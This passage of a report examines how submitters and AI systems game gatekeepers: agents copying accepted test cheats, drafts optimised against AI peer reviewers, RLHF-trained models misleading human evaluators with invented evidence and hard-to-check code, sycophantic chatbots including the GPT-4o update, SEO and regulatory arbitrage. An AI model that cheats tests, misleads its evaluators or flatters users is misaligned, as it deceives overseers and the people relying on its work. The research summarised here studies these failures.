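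Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label accounted for some of this. Vaid showed agents the same cheat under different labels, and in one experiment 96% copied it when the record marked it as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the cheats and approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so a cheat was the only example of how to pass, whatever its label. On this evidence, publicly revoking a bad approval reduces copying, but much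 less than not granting it in the first place.

The copying carried over to new problems mainly when the same agent continued in the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in that conversation cheated 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

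This seems at odds with Liang and colleagues' finding that notes carried bad habits over to new tasks very well, often better than a full transcript of the earlier sessions. The difference may be that their notes came from up to ten sessions and often recorded a general procedure, while Vaid's came from a single problem. If so, giving every applicant the same form each year gives a copied trick more chances to become a habit than changing the questions does.

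The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Automated tests assigned most of the labels in these experiments and an AI reviewer assigned the rest, so no person approved anything. The experiments therefore show that agents respond to approval, but not that they can work out what a human official likes.

### Trying drafts on a practice reviewer

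A practice reviewer lets a submitter go through hundreds of rejections in private. The submitter gives an AI model the gatekeeper's published criteria and asks it to review a draft. A second model revises the draft in response, and the first model reviews it again. The submitter keeps the new version if it scores better, repeats the process, and sends in the best version. The gatekeeper sees only that submission and cannot count the attempts behind it.

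Most of the research concerns scientific peer review, where both the papers and the reviewing guidelines are public. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that revised more than 500 recent preprints, each for up to eight rounds. It could change how a paper presented its work, but not the experiments, figures, equations or results. Three AI reviewers scored the papers out of ten under official conference guidelines. On average across the three, scores rose by 1.21 points and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. That share ranged from 58% with GPT-5-mini as the reviewer to 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.

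A simpler system, which also revised papers over several rounds but had no adversarial aim, raised the scores of 53% of a smaller set of papers by at least a point with one reviewer, and 42% with another. So an honest author who keeps revising until an AI reviewer approves the paper will probably get some of the same score increase.

The substance of a paper still affected the AI reviewers' scores somewhat. For papers with concrete gaps in their evidence, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. The reviewers' comments also contained information that the scores didn't reflect. In about one in six of the rounds in which a paper's overall score rose, the reviewer criticized its weaknesses more severely than before.

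Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract of each paper. Their main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. They compared eight AI reviews of each paper before the revision with eight after it, and counted the revision as a success only if the rise in score was statistically significant. With the best of three methods for each paper, about 38% succeeded. The average gain among the successes was 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Each paper took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

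Some of those successes are probably luck, since three independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, but the 38% is well above that. The results for 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications* are weaker. Gains were significant for four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, the number that luck alone would produce.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) put 984 papers from a leading conference on language technology through ten rounds of AI review and revision. To measure how much scores vary by chance, the study also had the AI reviewer score the unedited papers again.

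| What the revising system could change | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Presentation only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Hatzel and colleagues summarize this as a significant increase in score for up to 35% of papers. However, their significance test applies to the average score, and 27% of papers scored higher without any edits. A fairer summary is that after changes to presentation, the share of papers whose scores rose exceeded the share whose scores fell by about 14 percentage points, while without edits the two shares were nearly equal. Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores further, perhaps because the invented results contradicted other parts of the paper or because the model rarely invented any.

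This effect is much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues report. Their system chose its edits more deliberately and kept only the versions that scored better. Versions selected this way also tend to be ones that got lucky reviews, so part of the measured gain can vanish when someone reviews the paper again.

### Whether the gains carry over to people

None of these three studies sent the revised papers to human reviewers, so none shows whether the edits would make people's judgments less accurate. Li and colleagues assume that experts would think the old and new abstracts equally good. Hatzel and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the improvements would persuade people.

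They compared AI scores with the scores that human reviewers had given the same papers. The best combination of model and instructions reached a correlation of 0.276, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving every paper 2.5 out of 5 would have come closer to the human scores, on average, than any of the AI reviewers did. But the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.312, so the best AI reviewer predicted a human score almost as well as a second human did.

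If each human score combines a judgment that reviewers share with a personal reaction that they don't, the correlation between the AI score and the shared judgment is 0.276 / √0.312, or about 0.49. The true figure is probably lower, because Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI review with the human review closest to it. Still, a practice reviewer could predict a panel's shared judgment moderately well even if it predicts individual members' scores poorly.

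A correlation between AI and human judgments across ordinary papers still doesn't show what happens when a system edits one paper to raise its AI score. AI and human reviewers may both favor strong papers for their quality, while the edits may raise only the AI score. Li and colleagues' revisions also worked on AI reviewers that hadn't been used for practice, though less often. That suggests AI models share some preferences, but it is weak evidence about people because the models learn from much the same text. Jackson and colleagues, who had a commercial reason to care about this question, preferred to train Composer on real users because models that simulate users inevitably introduce errors.

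Some of the gain probably carries over to human reviewers, since people also respond to how a submission presents its case, but we can't tell how much from these studies. Hatzel and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to have people review the papers again after the edits. But a gatekeeper can test this by having an old submission revised against an AI reviewer and giving the original and the revision to different members of its own panel.

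The studies also used general-purpose models with public guidelines, and none fitted a practice reviewer to a particular panel's past decisions. A fitted reviewer might predict that panel better, and if the work on personalization applies here, it might not need many decisions. But nobody has shown this for a review in actual use.

When the reviewers themselves use AI, much less of what a system learns from an AI practice reviewer has to carry over to human judgment. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated and only 43% entirely human. The estimate comes from Pangram, a company that makes software to detect AI-written text. Such software makes mistakes, but if the estimate is even roughly right, some authors could have practised on the same model that later wrote their review.

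## What happens to human judgment when approval is the target

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether gains against a practice reviewer carry over to people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to fit chatbots to people's preferences. People grade or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model serves as the practice reviewer. Wen and colleagues trained small models this way, then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after the training.

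Evaluators judged the model's work on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. An evaluator with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could write tests and run the program on them. The 10 evaluators were students with experience in the programming language. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

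The models trained against three practice reviewers. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The third, for programming, approved any program that passed the two simplest tests, because Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that students mostly ran a couple of simple tests.

| Task and practice reviewer | Rise in human approval | False-pass rate, before and after | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
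|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. The false-pass rates are for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

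The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than guessing. If the model was still right about half the time, as it was at the start, evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones (2 × 58.5 − 100), so an approved answer was less likely to be right than a rejected one.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people weren't responsible for the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. According to the evaluators' comments, the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The faulty programs had become harder to read and often passed the few tests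 the evaluators wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false-pass rate increased much less than it had with the practice reviewers. Human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing because training had not rewarded the models for their arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A gatekeeper could face the same problem with a submitter that gets better at the work but not at describing it.

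### How far the result can be trusted

The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of 5,000 tokens, and a reviewer with a day might catch much more. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the evaluators' skill. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and is barely significant (p = 0.049). The models also never trained on the verdicts of the people who later judged them, so the experiment concerns general human weaknesses rather than the habits of particular reviewers.

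Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR conference's blog. They examined the code and found that the reading model had trained on only the first 482 tokens of each passage. By their estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The practice reviewers had not seen the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer was right, only whether the argument sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

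They then repaired one of the three settings, which used general chatbot votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the practice reviewer, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again withheld part of the passage but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but unlike in the original experiment, its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. They did not rerun the programming task, where the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

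Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges also have limited time and information. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions this. They are right that the experiment is poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. But they did not repeat the human evaluation, and their criticism doesn't change its finding that people approved more of the wrong answers after training than before.

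The flawed version of the experiment may be more relevant to a gatekeeper. A firm that can't do the work resembles a model that hasn't read the passage, because neither can raise its score by being right. A procurement officer who sees the bid but not the future roadworks resembles the practice reviewer. A competent firm is closer to the model in the repaired experiment, which could score well by being right. If the comparison holds, optimizing for approval should do the most damage among the submitters the review is meant to exclude.

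### Why selection alone shifts the mix

A submitter can get some of the same effect without training anything, by writing many drafts and sending the one that scores best with a practice reviewer. Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus its appeal, where appeal is everything that raises the score without serving the purpose of the review. Suppose also that quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, and that appeal has four times the variance of quality. Let one unit be the standard deviation of quality.

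The variance of the score is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24 units. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.6 units above it in this case. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it accounts for a fifth of the gain, about 1.1 units, and appeal accounts for the other 4.5.

| Drafts to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal | Gain in quality if chosen for quality alone |
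|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

Quality rises in every row, but an approval can still become much less informative. Suppose the office approves any bid that scores at least 3 units above the average draft of an ordinary firm. An ordinary firm's first draft passes 9% of the time. A weak firm, whose drafts average 3 units lower in quality, passes only 0.36% of the time, so an ordinary firm is about 25 times as likely to pass. If each firm sends the best of 100 drafts, the ordinary firm almost always passes and the weak one passes 31% of the time. The ordinary firm is then only about three times as likely to pass, although both firms' bids are better than before.

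If the office raised its bar to 5.5 units, about half of the ordinary firms' selected bids would pass, and fewer than 1% of the weak firms' selected bids would. But an ordinary firm that still sends its first draft would also pass less than 1% of the time. It would do no better than a weak firm that selects from 100 drafts, and would soon have to start selecting too.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about this kind of selection. Let g be 1 for drafts with some unwanted trait and 0 for the rest, and let U be the share of drafts that score no higher than a given one. Choosing the best of N drafts changes the frequency of the trait by

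N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The factor U^(N−1) is the chance that a draft beats N − 1 others. The trait therefore becomes more common if drafts that have it are more likely to win. For example, suppose that 10% of drafts overstate the firm's experience, and that these drafts outscore 70% of all drafts on average. Choosing the better of two drafts then raises the share of overstated ones from 10% to 14%. With larger N, what matters is how common the trait is among the very highest scores. If no draft has the trait, selection can't produce it.

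### When quality falls

In the example with 100 drafts, quality rose because it was unrelated to appeal. If more appealing drafts tend to be lower in quality, selection can reduce quality. With the variances used here, this happens when the correlation between appeal and quality is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.75, selecting the best of 100 drafts raises appeal by 4.4 units and lowers quality by 0.9 units.

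Limited time is an obvious reason for such a correlation. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, sometimes so much that a fixed wage is better for the employer than a bonus.

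Suppose that a firm has ten days to prepare a bid. If it spends q days planning the roadworks, it gains 3√q units of quality, and if it spends a days on presentation, it gains k√a units of appeal. The square roots mean that each extra day adds less than the one before. The score is highest when

a / q = (k / 3)²

With k = 3, the firm spends five days each on planning and presentation. Then it learns from past decisions what reviewers respond to, and k doubles to 6. It now scores highest with two days of planning and eight of presentation. Its score rises from 13.4 to 21.2, while quality falls from 6.7 to 4.2.

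AI could also raise quality. If a system can produce in one day a presentation so good that further work adds nothing, the firm has nine days left for planning, and quality rises to 9. Quality falls only if extra effort on appeal keeps improving the bid's chances. AI-written bids would therefore be less of a risk to an office whose reviewers ignore polish beyond a certain level than to one whose reviewers always prefer the more polished of two bids.

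### Selecting for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models meant to change their minds. In some conditions, a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations selected the reply it scored as most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at every turn. With two openly available models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, and the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. With commercial models, the extra effect averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

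Across the study, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is consistent with the effort trade-off if convincing claims are easier to produce than true ones. Information about each person, such as age, politics and initial opinion, added only 0.43 points. That is mildly reassuring for an office worried about submitters who study its reviewers, although the information did not include anyone's past decisions.

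Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which showed texts on political issues to 835 people in the United States. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by contrast, imitation made no detectable difference. Training on a record of what persuaded people evidently doesn't guarantee a more persuasive system, although here the pairs came from the same data that the model had already imitated, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

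Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model to persuade one AI model and then tested it on two others. It became more persuasive with all three, though its gain with one of the new models was small in conversations of several rounds. The result adds to the evidence that gains carry over between AI reviewers, but it isn't evidence about people, because the 45 people in the study only judged whether the AI models' reactions were plausible.

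### When users' ratings are the approval

Ratings from a product's users are vulnerable to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with people and flatter them. This is true even though users are the people the product should serve, so their ratings might be expected to track quality better than a stranger's verdict on a bid.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one AI model. They told one to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, but when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 82% to 9%.

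| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The most accurate version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on their own emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

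Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in these studies chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the most accurate version's manner rather than its honesty. The agreeable versions got no better ratings than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time. Extra flattery seems to have stopped raising ratings at about the level that ordinary training had produced.

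The harm done by agreeing with a user also depends on whether the user is right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. On questions that contained a misconception, the less sycophantic chatbot gave the more accurate answer 68% of the time, and the more sycophantic one did so 23% of the time. On another set of questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer who tests a system only with questions free of misconceptions could easily miss the problem.

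On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI missed the problem before release and began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as Cursor rewards accepted suggestions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The company calls this an early assessment and does not estimate how much the ratings contributed. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term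 feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had trained on, so a model that had learned to win ratings was likely to do well in them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurements to support their concern, and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release because of such judgments even when the ratings look good.

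## What search engine optimization teaches a gatekeeper

A search engine selects and orders the pages people see, and its operator keeps most of the ranking rule secret. In search engine optimization (SEO), site owners try to work out the rule from the search results. They change a page, wait, check its new rank and read the pages that rank above it.

A ranking can give a submitter much more information than a verdict. The order of five pages carries up to about 6.9 bits (log₂ 120), while an approval or rejection carries at most one bit.

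Some SEO improves a page, for example by giving it a title that makes clear what it is about. In its spam policies, Google uses the word "spam" only for techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently.

### Ranking contests

It is hard to tell what site owners learn from rankings on the open web, because so many things change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues therefore organized a contest, described in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017). They had 52 students write short texts for 31 search queries, such as "used car parts", and rewarded high ranks with extra exam credit. Each student competed on three queries, usually against four others, for eight rounds. After each round the students saw how the texts had ranked, but they knew nothing about the ranking rule, which combined 25 features.

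The losers imitated the winners. When a text lost at least four times in a row before winning, its features, such as the share of search terms it contained, moved steadily closer to those of earlier winners, whether they had started higher or lower.

Raifer and colleagues also proved that imitation makes sense for an author who knows almost nothing about the ranking rule. The author might believe only that some number of mentions of a search term is best, and that a text scores worse the further it is from that number. If a text with three mentions loses to one with eight, the best number can't be three or fewer, so the loser should add mentions. If each change also carries a small penalty, the author minimizes worst-case regret by moving to the nearest version that could still be the best. The winner has no reason to change anything. The contest's actual rule was more complicated, but the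 students behaved much as the proof predicts.

The researchers then trained a program on fewer than 160 past rankings to predict which of the previous round's losers would win next. Its only inputs were how each text had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. Raifer and colleagues report 87.8% accuracy, but predicting that every text will lose would be 75.3% accurate. A more useful measure is how often the program picked the right winner, which was about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. The program is in effect a practice reviewer fitted to one gatekeeper's decisions. A human panel would be harder to predict, because this gatekeeper was software that applied its rule consistently.

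The share of texts that human judges found relevant to the query fell during the contest. The organizers caused part of this decline. From the second round, they rewarded texts that differed from a sample text, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. Students also overused search terms more often after the organizers raised the rewards halfway through, even though they risked a penalty for it.

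### Contests between language models

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran similar contests between small language models and compared them with a student contest. The models also imitated winners, and their texts were more alike than the students'. After seven rounds, four students had produced an average of 3.8 different texts per query, and four language models 3.6 or 3.75, depending on their instructions. That difference is tiny, but the models' contests continued for 30 rounds. When all five contestants used Google's Gemma model, only about 2.5 of the five texts were still different from one another.

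All the authors in a contest used the same model and differed only in the persona the researchers gave them, such as an editor or an English teacher. This setup exaggerates the loss of variety on the web, but it fairly represents five firms that write their bids with the same vendor's software. The choice of model affected the contests more than the ranking rule did. Telling the models not to copy preserved more variety but seemed to lower the quality of the top-ranked texts.

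Language models are also good at raising a text's ranking. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports tests in which automated authors improved their rankings more than human authors did under every ranking rule. Their gains were largest when the author and the ranker were of the same type. *RLRF* (2025) describes how to train an automated author on pairs of texts, one ranked high and the other low by a hidden rule. A procurement office that publishes bids with their rankings would supply the same kind of training data.

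The latest of these experiments, *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), used a language model as the ranker too. It simulated 20 rounds of rewriting in six areas, including shopping, news and debate. In each round, it identified the five features that best distinguished the top 10% of documents, and a second model rewrote some of the others to match. At the start, documents that resembled the top-ranked ones tended to be slightly better, as judged by a third model. This correlation weakened in all six areas, falling from 0.20 to 0.10 for web search questions. In a control that used randomly chosen features as the target, it barely changed in two areas and fell by about a third as much in another.

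Gao and colleagues conclude that success in the ranking became a less reliable sign of quality. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared quality with a document's resemblance to the winners instead of with its rank. Quality and variety mostly held steady. The results differ from those of Mordo and colleagues' contests, perhaps because the authors in Gao and colleagues' study received targets for five features, while those in the contests could read and copy the winning texts. If so, an office that publishes whole winning bids should expect its bids to become more alike than those of an office that publishes only what the winners had in common.

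### One cycle of gaming and response

Google's dispute with site owners who lend their sites' reputations to other companies shows how such a contest develops outside the laboratory. Google generally assumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. Some owners of well-regarded sites exploited this by publishing other companies' pages, which then ranked higher than they would have elsewhere. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos".

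In March 2024, Google banned the practice under the name "site reputation abuse". It also banned mass-produced pages of little value and the purchase of expired web addresses to exploit their old reputation. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), all three practices had been growing in popularity, so the rules came after the gaming was common. Google began enforcing the other two bans at once but gave site owners until May to comply with the ban on site reputation abuse, as the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported. After that, a Google reviewer could impose a "manual action", which lowers the offending pages in the results or removes them. Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration.

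An owner could respond by moving the pages. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) warns that moving them to another established site may create the same violation there. Moving them to a new site with no reputation is much less likely to be a problem. Google's current policies also allow wider penalties for owners who set up new sites or sections to continue a violation.

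Publishers complained, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. It had found that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The Commission considered such partnerships a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). A breach of the law can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

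Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) ended these penalties for searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from August 30. For those searches, Google may instead treat the borrowed section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere.

The European remedy looks like the better defence in principle. Google's reviewers still have to judge whether a section breaks the policy, but a mistake does less harm because the section can lose only the advantage it got from its host. A procurement office could similarly score a subcontractor on its own record instead of the lead contractor's. It is unclear whether the remedy works as well as a penalty, but comparing search results inside and outside Europe could help to answer that.

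The dispute also made Google explain its judgments more fully. Its reviewers now consider whether a section matches the host site's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same content appears on other sites. No single factor is decisive. Some will probably stay useful longer than others, since matching a site's typography takes much less effort than producing original content.

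### How long the defences last

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo from October 2022 to September 2023. Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimized, showed signs of lower text quality, and relied more on affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader buys a product. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Changes to the ranking rules, especially Google's, improved the results for a while, but the results then got worse again.

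Product reviews attract unusually heavy optimization because they lead directly to sales, so the study is weak evidence about search in general. It also predates the 2024 policies and the spread of AI-written answers above the search results. But its finding that improvements were temporary is relevant to any gatekeeper that revises its criteria and then considers the problem solved.

### Optimizing for AI answers

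Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of a list of links, and site owners compete to be cited in it. Few readers click the citations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source cited in it, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result.

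Early attempts to influence these answers could be crude. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a company could get Google's AI summaries to repeat that it was the best in its field by publishing, even on its own website, an article that ranked it first. In May 2026 Google extended the wording of its spam policies to cover manipulation of AI answers. The same month it published a guide for site owners with a section on misconceptions about this kind of optimization.

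Some of the usual advice does seem to be mistaken. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. They tested practices that consultants recommend, first by comparing pages across all websites and then by comparing pages of the same website. These are the results for their larger collection, about home internet providers:

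| Practice | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within a website is statistically significant. The practices look effective in comparisons across websites because the sites that use them are cited more for other reasons. Lists of questions, for example, appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Comparing winning and losing bids can mislead a vendor in the same way.

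Within a website, pages were cited more often when their title or a paragraph closely matched the questions people asked. That match could be an improvement, if the page answers those questions, or gaming, if it only repeats their wording. A reviewer faces the same ambiguity when a bid echoes the language of the tender.

The engines' choices were also unstable. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. Pages' citation counts in one two-week period explained 40% of the variation in the next period's counts, but only 14% in a period ten weeks later. Past citations are therefore a poor guide to future ones, and similar pages get different results for no reason their owners could discover.

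Some of the inconsistency came from brand names rather than content. In an experiment with fixed product descriptions, the small model behind the ChatGPT answers ranked the same description in its top three 80% of the time under one brand name and 39% under another, even though it was told the names were random. A procurement office that uses AI to compare bids could run the same test by swapping the bidders' names.

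### What a public office cannot copy

Frequent rule changes help a search engine more than they would help most public offices. Suppose new criteria cut the road office's false-pass rate to 10%, and submitters then learn enough to raise it steadily to 50% over six months, where it stays. If the office changed its criteria every month, 74% of the bids it approved would be good, compared with 56% if it changed them every six months and 45% if it changed them every three years. These figures assume that every change works equally well and that submitters learn about it only from verdicts. But a regulator usually has to announce new criteria in advance, so submitters can start adapting before the change takes effect.

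Google can often say very little about its updates. When it released a spam update in August 2025, it gave few details beyond the timing and scope, and Search Engine Roundtable (2025) noted that affected sites could take many months to recover. A regulator that rejects an application, by contrast, normally has to give reasons the applicant can challenge, and has to treat similar applications alike. It could not defend a process that gave the same application different results at different times, even if that made the process very hard to game.

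The contrast is weaker in Europe than it used to be. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to rank sites under transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search. In disputes over borrowed reputations, Google now promises European sites quick answers to reconsideration requests, more detailed reasons and access to outside dispute resolution. Google's experience under these rules will be a better guide for regulators than its earlier record.

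A search engine can also compare billions of pages and detect the same text on hundreds of sites, while a procurement office may see a few dozen bids for a contract and none of the bids submitted to other offices. But the office knows who its bidders are and can question them, visit their work sites and check how their earlier contracts turned out. A construction firm also can't replace its name and record as easily as a site owner can register a new web address.

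## What regulatory arbitrage teaches a gatekeeper

A construction firm can't easily replace its record, but it may be able to change how the rules classify it. Suppose the road office accepts bids only from companies at least five years old. A firm founded last year buys a dormant ten-year-old company and bids in its name. Every statement in the bid is true and the bidder meets the requirement, but the people who would maintain the roads have one year's experience.

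In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the legal scholar Victor Fleischer defines regulatory arbitrage as taking advantage of a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce or avoid regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, similarly says it targets the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The idea applies equally to a product or a bid when the submitter gets a better classification while the substance stays the same.

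Regulatory arbitrage is a form of gaming that need not deceive anyone. An office that suspects a lie can compare the bid with the facts, but if the road office checked the company register, it would only confirm that the bidder is old enough. The fault is in the rule, which uses a company's age as a stand-in for its experience, and rules usually take longer to change than a decision on one bid. Arbitrage is harder to distinguish from deception when a classification depends on an estimate, because an estimate can be biased without being provably false.

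### Securities built to reach a rating

Credit rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade debt by how likely it is to default, with AAA as the best grade. Many pension funds, banks and insurers face rules that favour highly rated securities, so for an issuer a good rating works much like an approval.

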